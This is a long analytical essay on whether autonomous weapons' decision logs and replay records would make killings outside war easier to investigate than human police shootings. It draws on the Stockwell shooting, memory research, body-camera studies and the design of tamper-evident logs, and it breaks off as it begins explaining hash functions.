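# Whether machine records make autonomous killings easier to investigate than human shootings

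## What an investigation into a killing must find out

When police or other state agents kill someone outside war, human rights law obliges the state to investigate. These investigations rely heavily on the shooter's account, which may be self-serving, pieced together afterwards, or missing. Some writers on military robots have suggested that machines could leave better records. Whether such records would make a killing easier to investigate than a human shooting is relevant to a wider dispute about per-decision human control. This is a rule that a human must make each decision to use lethal force.

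Suppose a police officer shoots a man at a roadblock and later tells investigators that he saw the man reach for a gun. Now suppose instead that an armed police drone kills the man there, and that no officer selected him as a target. The drone's memory holds a time-stamped entry showing that it classified the object in his hand as a firearm with a score of 0.91.

Investigators can question the officer, who may lie, misremember or decline to answer. For the drone, they can read the log entry instead, provided that somebody kept it and hands it over. The entry establishes only that the software scored the object as a firearm. Investigators must still find out whether the man was holding one, what in the image produced the score, and whether anybody should have sent the drone out with a rule that let it fire at a score of 0.91.

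### The duty to investigate

The duty to investigate comes from the right to life. Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to take life arbitrarily, but it does not mention investigations. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, interpreted the duty as implicit in the obligation to protect life in its 2018 *General comment No. 36*. The Covenant's general duty to ensure the rights in the treaty and its duty to give victims and their relatives an effective remedy reinforce the duty to investigate.

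A state must investigate whenever it knows, or should know, of a death that may have been unlawful, even if the family has not lodged a complaint. The UN Human Rights Committee says states have a special duty to investigate alleged violations when their officials seem to have used guns or "other potentially lethal force" outside the fighting in a war. That wording doesn't require a person to have fired the weapon, so it covers a death caused by a police robot or drone as clearly as it covers a shooting by an officer.

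In peacetime, a state must investigate every death its agents cause, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing. Every death caused by a police force's autonomous weapons would therefore require an investigation, and the quality of the evidence would matter each time. During hostilities, international standards initially require only an assessment after the operation, then a full investigation once there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime.

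The UN Human Rights Committee requires states' investigations to be independent, impartial, prompt, thorough, effective, credible and transparent. For details, it refers states to international standards such as the Minnesota Protocol on the Investigation of Potentially Unlawful Death, a 2016 UN document. Under those standards, investigators may not belong to the unit or agency under suspicion or answer to its chain of command. They need legal power to compel witnesses and demand evidence, and they must pursue evidence that could clear a suspect as well as evidence that could incriminate him.

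At a minimum, investigators must take all reasonable steps to identify the dead person, preserve evidence of the cause of death, find witnesses, establish the time, place and manner of death, and determine who took part and what each person was responsible for. The evidence they must preserve includes data on phones, computers and cameras, so data stored in a weapon would fit within the existing rules. The UN Human Rights Committee normally expects a criminal investigation rather than only a disciplinary inquiry, followed by a prosecution if the evidence supports one.

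"All reasonable steps" is a standard of effort, so investigators can meet it and still fail to explain a death, for example because the only witness died or the camera was off. Whether a state has done its duty is therefore separate from investigability, which is how far an outside investigator can establish what happened, why, whether it was lawful and who is responsible. Investigability depends on what evidence exists and who controls it, which may differ between human shootings and autonomous killings.

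### Five questions

The requirements in the general comment and the international standards sort fairly naturally into five questions.

1. What happened? Investigators need the identity of the dead person, the cause of death, and the order of events before and after the fatal moment.
2. Why did the officer or the weapon use force? States must establish the reasons for targeting a particular person, and the procedures their forces followed before, during and after the killing.
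3. Was the force lawful? Police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. They may not, for instance, use it to stop an escaping convict who poses no serious and imminent threat to anyone.
4. Who is responsible? The inquiry has to reach past whoever fired to superiors, to failures of planning, and to policies that may have contributed to the death.
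5. What do the family and the public learn? The next of kin should receive relevant details, have legal standing and be able to present new evidence. The public should see the findings, with only those redactions that are absolutely necessary.

One piece of evidence rarely helps equally with all five questions. Video from a street camera may answer the first almost completely but help little with the second. The second and third also overlap, though this does not in itself make either human or autonomous killings easier to investigate. Under European human rights law, for example, the lawfulness of a shooting depends partly on what the officer honestly believed, for good reasons, at the time (the honest belief test, from the 1995 case of *McCann v. United Kingdom*). A human shooter's reason for firing is therefore part of the legal test. A weapon has no beliefs, so investigators would have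 to examine the beliefs of the people who built it, approved it and sent it out.

Machine records can therefore make some questions about a killing easier to answer but not others. For example, they might provide an excellent record of the final four seconds without helping the family learn who was to blame.

### The weapon and its records

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages a target without a human deciding on that engagement. Christof Heyns, a lawyer who then held the UN mandate on unlawful killings, used essentially this definition in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) and noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch had endorsed it. He added that "autonomy" in this sense has nothing to do with free will. People set the weapon's goals and decide to switch it on, but they do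 not choose the particular person it attacks. An autonomous killing here means a death that such a weapon causes outside armed conflict, unless the context makes clear otherwise.

The boundary is less clear in practice. Heyns described systems in which a person watches the machine and can override it. He pointed out that this person may have little real control, because the machine can act far faster than they can and they may have no practical access to the information behind its choice. He counted such systems as autonomous in effect. An investigator therefore cannot treat a name on a duty roster as proof that anyone made a decision.

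The machine record is everything the system stored about an engagement, and it may contain a decision log and a replay record. A decision log is a time-stamped list of what the system detected, how it classified each detection, what scores it gave and what it did. The entry about the man at the roadblock belongs to a decision log. A replay record holds the raw sensor data, exact software version and settings that an engineer would need to run the same decision again.

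An investigator who has only the log can learn that the score was 0.91, but with a replay record she can also run the same images through the same software and check that it produces 0.91. She can then darken the scene or remove the object from the man's hand to see whether the score changes. She can also compare the raw images with the log's description of them. A weapon could keep a log but no replay record, or neither, depending on what its makers and buyers wanted. Raw sensor data also takes up far more storage than a list of scores, which gives designers a reason to discard it.

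### The claim for machine records

Set out in steps, the argument that machines would be easier to investigate runs as follows.

1. After a human shooting, the main evidence about the decision to fire is the shooter's own account.
2. That account is often self-serving, reconstructed afterwards or missing.
3. An autonomous weapon can record, as events unfold, what its sensors detected, how its software classified it and what the weapon then did.
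4. Independent investigators can obtain that record intact and make sense of it.
5. Therefore an autonomous killing is, other things being equal, easier to investigate than a human shooting.

Writers seldom make the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from people who wrote mainly about war and disagreed over whether the weapons should exist.

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons why military robots might one day behave better than soldiers. The last was that robots working alongside soldiers could objectively monitor the conduct of all parties and report violations. He repeated the point a few years later in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* and added that the robots could provide evidence.

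He had some reason to want an extra witness. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. (Failing to agree is weaker than refusing, and the figures concern troops in a war, so they do not translate directly into a rate of silence among police officers.)

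But Arkin's robot records what others do. The argument above requires a weapon to supply evidence about a killing it carried out itself, which is harder. Even footage of other people's actions may reach investigators only through the army that owns the robot. When the weapon itself has killed, its record may incriminate the force that deployed it and the company that sold it, and they are the most likely to control the data. Arkin also insisted that a human, not the machine, must always ultimately bear responsibility for its use.

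Heyns, a critic who wanted states to halt the development and use of these weapons, came closer to the argument itself. Robots can leave a digital trail, he wrote, which "potentially allows better scrutiny of their actions than is often the case with soldiers". This is a real but hedged concession on the third step. Engineers have to build the trail in, so he suggested requiring states, as a condition of any use of such weapons, to install recording devices and review all footage after every lethal use, whoever was killed.

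Heyns did not extend this concession to responsibility. He listed the candidates (programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, political leaders) and found difficulties with assigning blame to them. A commander, for instance, is ordinarily responsible for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known that it was coming, but he may not understand the software well enough to be held responsible under that test. The worry that no human can fairly be held responsible for some of these deaths is now called the responsibility gap. The gap concerns the people behind the weapon, so even a perfect recording of the weapon's behaviour during the engagement would not close it.

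Laura Bruun addresses the fourth step most directly, in an article on how military AI would affect investigations of unlawful conduct in war, written for Just Security, an online publication on law and security. Her answer depends on the task. She writes that collecting evidence may become easier, because digital logs can preserve the moments before an attack and auditors can review the algorithms. But she cautions that with machine learning, an investigator may see the system's inputs and outputs and be unable to trace the process between them.

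She argues that the evidence is likely to become harder to assess. To tell an accident from a violation, an investigator has to establish what the users knew, or had reason to know, about the harm the system might cause. The users of an autonomous weapon may not have known when, where or against whom it would apply force. The relevant choices may also have been made months earlier and spread among engineers, testers and commanders, so that the failure belongs to an organisation more than to any one of its members.

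The Just Security analysis concerns the laws of war, which permit some harm to civilians and give states wide discretion over how they investigate. The rules for policing allow less of both. But the problem with foreseeability arises in policing too. If the roadblock drone mistook a phone for a gun, investigators would need to know whether its makers or the police had seen that mistake in testing, and the log of the killing would not show this. Her division also suggests that the case for machine records is strongest on the first of the five questions, and it helps identify where the case needs the most proof.

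The UN Human Rights Committee places that burden of proof on states. It says they should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. It lists legal responsibility among the open questions. Most other official discussion, including the long-running weapons talks in Geneva, has focused on war.

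### Why the evidence comes from other cases

People already use machines under their control to kill outside war. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached an explosive charge to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it towards a gunman who had killed five officers, and detonated the charge. In Haiti, police operations against armed gangs in 2025 and 2026 have used drones carrying explosives, although the fighting there arguably already amounts to an armed conflict. In both places people chose the targets, so an investigator could ask them why and check their answers against whatever the robot or drone had recorded.

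No autonomous killing outside armed conflict has been publicly confirmed, so there is no case in which investigators tried to answer the five questions from a weapon's own records, and nobody can compare success rates. The comparison has to draw on investigations of related cases, such as police shootings and deaths caused by self-driving cars or other automated systems that recorded data.

These cases are useful for learning whether records survive, who gets to read them and how far engineers can explain what a system did, but less useful for judging whether a killing was lawful. When an automated car kills a pedestrian, everyone agrees that something went wrong, and investigators look for the fault. A weapon that kills may have worked exactly as designed, so engineers could find no fault and investigators would still have to decide whether the killing was lawful.

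## Taking the human shooter's account

Suppose the officer at the roadblock has just shot the man. Before anybody takes a statement, the officer's superiors must decide where to put him, when to question him and whom he may talk to first. These decisions can change what he later says, and investigators cannot undo that change.

An officer who shoots someone may lie about it, misremember it, or give no account. Investigators can expose a lie by checking it against other evidence, and the threat of a perjury charge may discourage lying. That threat doesn't help an officer who misremembers, who needs careful questioning instead, but careful questioning won't stop an officer who intends to deceive. When an officer declines to speak or remembers nothing, investigators have to find another source.

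A weapon that logged its own decisions might avoid all these problems. The size of this advantage depends on how often the problems arise after human shootings, and on whether police could reduce them by handling the shooters differently.

### The shooting at Stockwell

Jean Charles de Menezes, a 27-year-old Brazilian electrician, left his block of flats in south London on the morning of 22 July 2005. Suicide bombers had killed 52 people on the city's transport system two weeks earlier, and four more bomb attacks had failed the day before. Police were watching the building because a gym card in a rucksack abandoned after the failed attacks had led them to another flat in it. They thought de Menezes might be the card's owner, Hussain Osman, and followed him by bus to Stockwell Underground station. Two firearms officers ran onto his train and shot him dead, holding their pistols within a few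 centimetres of his head. He was unarmed and had nothing to do with terrorism.

*Stockwell One* (2007) sets out the officers' statements. It is the report of the Independent Police Complaints Commission, which at the time investigated deaths at the hands of police in England and Wales. The two officers who fired, code-named Charlie 2 and Charlie 12, both wrote that they believed Jean Charles de Menezes was about to detonate a bomb and that they had shouted "armed police" before firing. Eight officers on the train recalled shouting those words or hearing them. None of the 17 passengers in the carriage remembered hearing "police" or "armed police" immediately before the shots.

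The officers may have lied about shouting "armed police" in the carriage, or some of them could have misremembered where they shouted it. The IPCC had no doubt that they had shouted it on the escalators and the platform a few seconds earlier. The passengers made mistakes too. Several took a plain-clothes surveillance officer, code-named Ivor, for the suspect, and one thought the gunmen had fired into the ceiling.

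Still, many of the passengers remembered hearing shouts such as "get down", "get out" and "he's here", which makes it harder to believe that all 17 missed or forgot a warning. The IPCC also thought it odd that an officer who believed he was facing a suicide bomber would announce himself and give the man a chance to detonate.

The two shooters' statements contained other gaps and errors. Neither man knew how many times he had fired, so a forensic scientist worked it out from the cartridge cases (six from Charlie 12's pistol and three from Charlie 2's). Both wrongly described de Menezes as wearing a bulky denim jacket. Their briefing had included a warning that the bombers could conceal explosives on their bodies. They may have seen what they expected to see, one may have picked up the detail from the other, or they may have wanted the killing to look more reasonable. An investigator cannot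 tell which from the two statements alone.

### What officers remember after a shooting

Research on memory can at least show how plausible the innocent explanations are. Artwohl (2002), in *Perceptual and Memory Distortion During Officer-Involved Shootings*, surveyed 157 officers from several police agencies who had been involved in shootings in 1999 or earlier. Of these officers, 84% reported that sounds had seemed muffled, 79% reported tunnel vision, 52% could not remember part of the event, and 46% could not remember some of their own actions. In addition, 21% had seen, heard or experienced something that they later found had not happened, or had happened very differently.

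These false memories can be detailed. One officer remembered seeing his partner go down in a spray of blood as he shot the suspect. When he ran over to help, he found his partner unharmed. The suspect had never fired. Artwohl (2003) collected case histories of other officers who had fired their weapons but could not remember doing so.

The survey is an imperfect guide to how often officers lose memories of a shooting. Officers volunteered for it and reported on their own memories, so some could have lied about having gaps. Artwohl also asked most of them to wait until after a group debriefing, because many did not notice their gaps until they heard other people's versions. In an earlier survey of 348 officers, who answered within five days and before their debriefing, only 22% reported any memory loss. The timing might partly explain why that figure is lower than Artwohl's 52%. Even 22% is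 high enough that an investigator shouldn't treat a memory gap as a sign of guilt.

An experiment can compare what people remember with what happened. For *Memory and the Operational Witness* (2015), Hope, Blocksidge and colleagues put 76 Canadian police officers, in pairs, through a simulated hostage-taking. One officer in each pair carried a training gun loaded with blanks and responded as they would on duty, while the other stood alongside and watched. At the climax, an actor playing the hostage-taker burst into the room, goaded the officers to shoot him and threw out his hands. His gun stayed in his waistband throughout.

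Of the 39 armed officers, 33 fired. Between 45 and 50 minutes later, all the participants wrote down what they remembered. What they chose to report was at least 92% accurate in both groups, but the armed officers gave fewer correct details of the confrontation than the observers did. The armed officers also had higher peak heart rates, and a statistical analysis suggested that this stress accounted for much of the difference in recall.

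The most troubling result for an investigator is that 18% of the officers wrongly wrote, without prompting, that the man had pointed a gun at them. These officers had no shooting to justify to a court, and the researchers had promised them confidentiality. The armed officers made the mistake no more often than the observers (15% against 22%, a difference well within chance). Hope and colleagues had designed the scene to make officers expect the gun to come out, and that expectation is the most likely explanation for the mistake.

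A gun pointed at an officer is among the strongest justifications he can offer for shooting. Without a recording, an investigator in a real case might hear this claim from a liar or from someone who sincerely remembers it, and both could be equally confident. The simulation shows that trained officers can wrongly remember a pointed gun in good faith less than an hour after the event. The 18% doesn't estimate how often this happens on duty, because the simulation was safer than a real shooting and the delay was much shorter.

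### From the scene to the statement

Police can reduce some of these problems in the hours after a shooting, though a step that helps with one may make another worse.

Investigators can begin by keeping the officers apart. Witnesses who talk to each other pick up details, often without noticing, and dishonest ones can agree on a story. Their separate statements may then share an unusual phrase or, more tellingly, the same mistake. After the Stockwell shooting, the chief inspector who looked after the firearms team told them not to discuss it in detail. The IPCC later proposed separating officers straight after such incidents, and Police Professional's *Critical recall* describes front-line officers' response as largely negative.

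The timing of the interview is harder to get right. Artwohl argued that officers may give fuller and more accurate statements if they wait at least 24 hours and get some sleep, provided they give investigators a brief outline at the scene. Top Cover, a magazine for British firearms officers, similarly argued for delaying full statements. According to Police Professional, police in Queensland disagreed, with some wanting to interview officers immediately after a shooting and others preferring to wait for two sleep cycles.

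Waiting to take an account gives memories time to fade and absorb new information. Hope and colleagues cite research on 861 soldiers in survival training, whose memories of stressful events were vulnerable to misleading information they received afterwards. An officer who goes home for the night may see the news, talk to a lawyer and learn who the dead man was.

If stress and tiredness justify delaying a police officer's account, they presumably justify delaying a civilian's too. Some of the Stockwell passengers fled to a pub near the next station and rang the police, who took their statements there with music playing. One woman spent four hours giving hers while a television showed coverage of the shooting. Another passenger complained that the officer interviewing her had warned that careless words could cost a policeman his job. When she could not remember where a man had boarded the train,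 the officer suggested a station and wrote it down. The IPCC called the difference in treatment between police and civilian witnesses unacceptable.

A sensible compromise is to take a short account immediately and a full one later. National police guidance in 2005 already recommended this. Officers were to make initial notes as soon as practicable, unless a lawyer advised otherwise, and could leave their formal statements until the shock had passed. At Stockwell a lawyer did advise otherwise, and Charlie 2 and Charlie 12 wrote nothing that day. At about 11:50 the next morning they learned that the man they had killed had no connection with the attempted bombings. They began their statements around 14:00, some 28 hours after the shooting. (The IPCC's conclusions give 36 hours, but its own clock times do not support that figure.)

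One early account did survive, because a team leader, code-named Terry, spoke to a detective at the station about twenty minutes after the shooting. According to the detective, Terry told him that the man had been leaning on a pole in the carriage and had not complied with a challenge, and that the officers had thought he was going to escape. The next day's statements did not mention a pole and described a man about to detonate a bomb. The change was important because an escaping suspect may not pose the kind of threat that justifies shooting him in the head.

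The IPCC's senior investigator judged that, apart from the claimed shouts, the later statements were probably more accurate than the first version, since de Menezes had not been leaning on a pole and had barely left his seat before Ivor pushed him back into it. Even an inaccurate early account can be useful, though, because investigators can compare it with the later one and ask why they differ.

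Investigators often cannot get an answer from the shooter. In November 2005 the IPCC interviewed Charlie 2 and Charlie 12 as suspects, and both said they would rely on their July statements. Charlie 2 declined to answer further questions, as did three colleagues who had been on the train. They were entitled to decline, and innocent people have good reasons to follow advice not to answer. But investigators then couldn't question them about the bulky jacket or Terry's first account.

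A police force can order its officers to explain a shooting, but in the United States this can limit how prosecutors use what they say. Since the Supreme Court's 1967 decision in *Garrity v. New Jersey*, prosecutors cannot use a statement against an officer in a criminal case if he made it under threat of dismissal. The right to silence does not apply to an autonomous weapon, although the people who control its data may have their own lawyers.

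Officers who do give statements may write them together. British police practice allowed this in 2005 because it treated officers as truthful witnesses until somebody suspected them of a crime. The Stockwell team wrote their statements together in a briefing room. The IPCC pointed out that police would be unlikely to let a group of freed hostages do the same. It conceded that the passengers might have produced clearer evidence if they had conferred. But they saw and heard different things from different places, and a court can test individual accounts against each other. Conferring removes the disagreements this testing relies on, so it may make the statements less useful as evidence, even if they are more consistent. British police chiefs changed their guidance in 2008 so that officers would not normally confer before giving their first accounts.

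The surveillance team's log shows that written records can also be changed after a shooting. A senior officer took the log about two and a half hours after the shooting, but the team got it back at a debriefing that evening to make amendments. One entry originally said that an officer believed the man was Osman, but the word "not" was added, reversing its meaning. One forensic examiner thought that someone other than the officer who wrote the entry had added the word with a different pen, while another found no evidence of different ink. The officer said he could only conclude that he had noticed an error and corrected it.

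He may have been telling the truth. According to other evidence in the IPCC's report, he told two colleagues that morning that he did not think the man was Osman. But because the team had the log back after learning that something had gone badly wrong, nobody could prove whether the amendment was a correction or a cover-up.

Body cameras raise a similar problem, since an officer may want to watch his footage before giving a statement. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, recommended in 2014 that officers be allowed to do so. Watching the footage can remind an honest officer of things he has forgotten and prevent innocent mistakes that lawyers would later exploit, but it also lets a dishonest officer see which lies the video would not contradict. Investigators may then receive a statement that matches the video and is vague about whatever the camera missed.

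Where the law depends on honest belief, an officer's mistaken belief is part of the evidence. If he believed that the man had drawn a gun, and the video shows a phone, watching the video before giving a statement may also lead him to leave the mistake out or explain it away. Investigators can avoid this by taking one statement before showing him the footage and another afterwards. Even then, the footage may not replace his memory. One SWAT officer told Artwohl that what he had imagined still felt more real than what he had seen on the tape.

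### What the inquest jury decided

In late 2008 the inquest into the Stockwell shooting heard from about 100 witnesses over roughly three months, including both men who fired. One of them, Charlie 12, had written his statement nearly three and a half years earlier. He broke down as he described the shooting. He said he had seen no alternative, and that he and others would have died if he had not acted.

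The coroner asked the ten jurors a series of factual questions. Morgan and Davis (2008) reported in *Menezes jury rejects police claim of lawful killing* that the jurors found Charlie 12 had not shouted "armed police" before firing. They accepted that de Menezes had stood up before Ivor grabbed him, but not that he had moved towards Charlie 12. Hughes (2008), in *Menezes*, counted seven firearms and surveillance officers whose evidence the jury had contradicted.

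The jurors returned an open verdict by eight to two, meaning they did not reach a conclusion about whether the killing was lawful. The coroner had given them only two options, lawful killing or an open verdict (RNZ, *Open verdict at Menezes inquest*, 2008). The family's lawyer called for a perjury investigation. But a jury can reject an officer's evidence without deciding that he lied, and the findings are compatible with either dishonesty or false memory. Prosecutors had decided in 2006 not to charge any individual officer, and that decision later came before the European Court of Human Rights.

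So much effort established fairly little. The jury could settle what had probably happened in the carriage, mostly thanks to witnesses who were not police officers, but it could not determine why the officers' accounts were wrong. If the shooting had happened on a deserted road at night, those accounts might have been the only evidence.

### Recording the human shooter

One objection to using the Stockwell case as support for machine records is that human shooters can be recorded too. A microphone on either officer would probably have settled whether he shouted, and a body camera might have shown whether de Menezes moved towards him. States could require armed officers to carry the kind of recording devices that Heyns wanted on autonomous weapons, without giving a machine any role in deciding whom to shoot.

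Some evidence from Stockwell is missing because the police did not use equipment they already owned. The commanders and the firearms team believed that the surveillance officers had positively identified de Menezes as Osman. The surveillance officers denied that any of them had said so. This was probably the most important factual dispute in the case, and nobody could replay the radio messages because the control room could not record them. The police had another control room with recording equipment. The IPCC said they should have used it and found their explanations for not doing so unsatisfactory.

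The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon that keeps records and an officer who wears a working camera. Comparing the weapon with an unrecorded officer attributes to autonomy a benefit that comes mostly from recording.

*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) reports the largest trial of these cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned 2,224 police officers in Washington DC to wear cameras or go without, and followed them for at least seven months. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on how often officers used force and how often civilians complained about them. Effects on other police activity and on court outcomes were similarly weak.

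Lum, Koper, Wilson and colleagues' 2020 review of 30 studies, *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, found that the cameras had no consistent effect on officers' use of force. Complaints tended to fall, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers were behaving better or people were just reporting less.

These results are disappointing for anyone who hoped that cameras would make police gentler. They provide little evidence about how easily shootings can be investigated, because the researchers mostly counted incidents of force and complaints. A camera could leave the number of shootings unchanged and still make each one much easier to investigate.

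Suat Çubukçu and colleagues (2021) studied how Chicago resolved complaints against its police. After officers began wearing cameras, investigators closed fewer complaints for lack of evidence and upheld more. Most complaints involve nothing as serious as a killing, and the city did not assign cameras at random, so the result may not apply directly to fatal shootings. But it suggests that recordings help investigators reach a conclusion, even where they do not change how officers behave.

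Cameras leave many problems unsolved. An officer can fail to switch on his camera, or can block the lens with his arms as he aims. The force may refuse to release the footage, and viewers may disagree about what it shows. Several of these problems would also affect an autonomous weapon's video, so they do not clearly make autonomous killings easier to investigate than human shootings.

The machine does keep one advantage. A camera on an officer's chest records roughly what was in front of him, but not what he noticed or how he interpreted it. The roadblock drone's decision log would contain the classification that led it to fire, stored at the time, which is more than any camera can capture about a human decision. Whether this amounts to knowing why the drone fired is another matter. (People do not always know their own reasons very well either.)

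### What investigators can learn by asking

When an officer has been recorded, investigators can also question him about the recording, which gives them information that a log can't. At Stockwell, Commander Cressida Dick, who was in charge of the operation, told her team to stop de Menezes from getting onto the train. When the IPCC asked what she had meant by "stop", she said it was an ordinary police word for stopping and detaining somebody. One firearms officer had taken the radio message to mean that he must stop the man immediately and at any cost. A perfect recording would have preserved the word, but not what she meant or how he understood it. Investigators discovered the misunderstanding because they had accounts from people at both ends of the radio.

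The accuracy of an officer's account depends partly on how investigators ask for it. Hope and colleagues also gave their participants 94 detailed questions of the kind investigators ask officers after shootings. The officers answered only 57% correctly, while what they had volunteered was at least 92% accurate. On questions about the hostage-taker's weapon, the armed officers were 55% accurate and the observers 71%. A long list of specific questions can push a willing witness into guessing, so it is better to let him tell the story first and then ask about the parts that need explaining.

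People also make admissions, sometimes against their own interests or those of their employer. Both men who shot de Menezes accepted that they had intended to kill him, so investigators did not have to argue over whether the shots were accidental. At the police force's criminal trial under health and safety law, the leader of the firearms team testified that the team could have intercepted de Menezes before he entered the station if it had been ordered earlier to prepare for an intervention. This testimony was evidence of a failure by the commanders that investigators could not have found in footage from the carriage.

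After an autonomous killing, investigators could question an engineer or a commander, who might volunteer that the police should never have sent out the drone, a judgment that a log entry would not contain. But neither of them decided to fire at the man who was killed, so they may know less about that decision than an officer who pulled the trigger would. A replay record might provide some of the missing information.

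Colleagues can also contradict each other. Investigators compared the accounts of the people involved and found that the surveillance officer who doubted that the man was Osman had told his team leader, who did not tell the control room. Records from two drones might also differ, for instance because one had a better view, but if both ran the same software they could easily make the same mistake.

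Police officers also make the same mistakes as one another, and they can be loyal to each other, as the army survey that Arkin cited suggests. All eight officers on the train at Stockwell supported the claim that somebody had shouted a warning, but the passengers contradicted them.

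## Preserving the machine's record and getting hold of it

Charlie 12 could still describe the Stockwell shooting to a jury more than three years later, though parts of his account were unreliable. The roadblock drone has no memory apart from its record, so investigators can find out what its software detected only if the drone stored that information at the time, the storage survived, and whoever has it now hands it over.

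A record's custodian is whoever physically or legally controls it. After an autonomous killing, the custodian will probably be the police force that deployed the weapon or the company that made it.

### What the drone would have to store

An entry reading "firearm, 0.91, fired" would technically be a decision log, but it would leave most of the investigators' questions open. A useful log would need at least these fields:

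- The time of each event, from a clock that agrees with an outside reference such as GPS. Investigators need this to line the log up with phone videos, radio messages and emergency calls.
- The drone's position, and the direction in which its camera and gun were pointing.
- The exact software version and all the settings, including the score at which the drone could fire.
- Who switched the weapon on, when, and what limits they set on the area, the length of the mission and the kinds of target.
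- Everything the sensors detected, including people the drone did not fire at, with the scores for other possible classifications. A score of 0.91 looks less solid if the same object scored 0.35 a tenth of a second earlier.
- The rule that allowed the drone to fire, and any check that failed or that the software skipped.
- Messages between the drone and its operators, including warnings, attempts to call off the attack, and periods when the radio link was down.
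- Each shot, and what the sensors detected afterwards, such as the man dropping the object or raising his hands.

Several of these fields concern the people behind the weapon more than its software. Manufacturers may leave some of them out unless forced to include them, and the law may require much less. For example, UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane, requires each car to store certain events, such as when the automated system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when it detected a collision. This is usually enough to establish whether the person or the system was driving. But the regulation doesn't require the car to store what its sensors detected, so investigators could get everything it entitles them to and still not know why the car failed to brake.

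### Why the replay record stays on board

A drone could protect its record by transmitting it to a computer on the ground as events happen. This works well for the decision log but badly for the replay record, which contains much more data.

Suppose the drone has a single colour camera with a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Each pixel takes three bytes (one each for red, green and blue), so an uncompressed frame takes about 6.2 MB. At 30 frames a second, the camera produces

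1,920 × 1,080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 187 million bytes, or 187 MB, every second.

If the drone also writes a 1 KB log entry, about a thousand characters of text, for each frame, the log grows by 30 KB a second, roughly 1/6,000 of the camera's output.

A slow radio link might carry one megabit, or 125 KB, a second. The decision log would use about a quarter of that. Sending the raw images as they were taken would need nearly 1,500 such links, and sending 30 seconds of them over one link would take more than 12 hours.

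Ordinary video compression could reduce the stream to perhaps 1 MB a second, which is still eight times too much for this link. It also discards detail, so if the drone's software analysed the images before compression, an engineer who later runs the compressed version through the same software may get a slightly different score. Designers could avoid this by having the drone's software analyse the compressed images, though that might make it less accurate.

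Storing the replay record on board is much easier. Thirty seconds of raw video takes up 5.6 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card, and an hour takes about 670 GB. The drone could continually record over its oldest images and lock the last few minutes whenever it fires. The manufacturer can keep a copy of each software version on the ground, so the drone needs to log only which version it was running. But the images may exist only on the drone until somebody retrieves it.

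### Weapons that destroy their own records

A one-way munition explodes when it hits its target, with its camera, computer and memory next to the charge. Fragments may survive, but investigators can't rely on finding a readable memory chip among them. An explosive weapon doesn't have to destroy its own record, though. The police robot in Dallas carried its charge on an extended arm and survived the blast with minor damage.

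A one-way munition with a working radio link could transmit its decision log until impact. But one of the main military reasons for using autonomous weapons is that links fail. When an enemy jams the signal between a drone and its pilot, the pilot can no longer choose the target, but software can finish the attack without him. The same jamming may prevent the drone from sending its log, so nobody on the ground may have a record of the most autonomous part of the mission.

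Links fail on crewed aircraft too. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Drake recounts in *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the gunship's video feed and its only datalink had both failed. Its crew returned to base and could answer questions, but an uncrewed munition that lost its link would leave investigators with only a crater and whatever its operators knew before they lost contact.

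This problem should be smaller in policing. Police would more often be working in a city with good phone coverage, against people without jamming equipment, and they would usually want their drone back. But police operations can also use one-way weapons, as the explosive drones in Haiti show. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) paper *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons for attacking people, once developed, could end up in law enforcement. Police who bought such weapons would also inherit an army's decisions about which recording equipment to pay for.

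Some proposed safety measures could make the loss of evidence worse. A group of government experts in Geneva has negotiated possible rules for autonomous weapons in war. Under its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. This is listed among the draft's measures for keeping weapons under human judgement and control.

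There are good reasons for the measure. A weapon that has lost contact could attack somebody after its mission should have ended, or lie unexploded in a field where a child could find it. An army also doesn't want an enemy to capture and copy it. But a weapon that blows itself up may destroy the only record from which investigators could replay a killing that happened a few minutes earlier. Disabling the weapon and leaving its memory intact would be better, and the draft's wording permits this. It contains no instruction to prefer that option, however, and no duty to record or keep data.

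The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh shows that an attacker may destroy a weapon to hide what happened. Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear weapons scientist, died on a road east of Tehran in November 2020. Early reports described a team of gunmen. In a 2021 reconstruction for the New York Times, Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi attributed the killing to Israel. They reported that a sniper more than a thousand miles away used a satellite link to fire a machine gun mounted in a parked pickup truck. Software corrected his aim for the 1.6-second delay in the signal. A person chose the target, so the killing was not autonomous.

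The planners also put explosives in the truck to tear the gun apart so that Iran could not reconstruct the attack. Bergman and Fassihi reported that this was the one part of the plan that failed. The blast threw the equipment into the air, and it landed broken beyond repair but largely in one piece, which left Iranian investigators with hardware to examine. Investigators can use hardware to establish that somebody used a machine, and perhaps where its parts came from. But it will hold a record of how the machine aimed only if the designers chose to store one, and designers who plan to blow up the weapon have a strong reason not to.

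### Detecting changes to the log

Even if the drone landed safely and the police handed over its log, investigators would want to know whether anybody had changed it. At Stockwell, two forensic examiners disagreed about the ink in a single added word. Engineers can do better with digital records by using techniques that make changes detectable.

The techniques start with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, always produces a code of 32 bytes. Changing one letter in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code.

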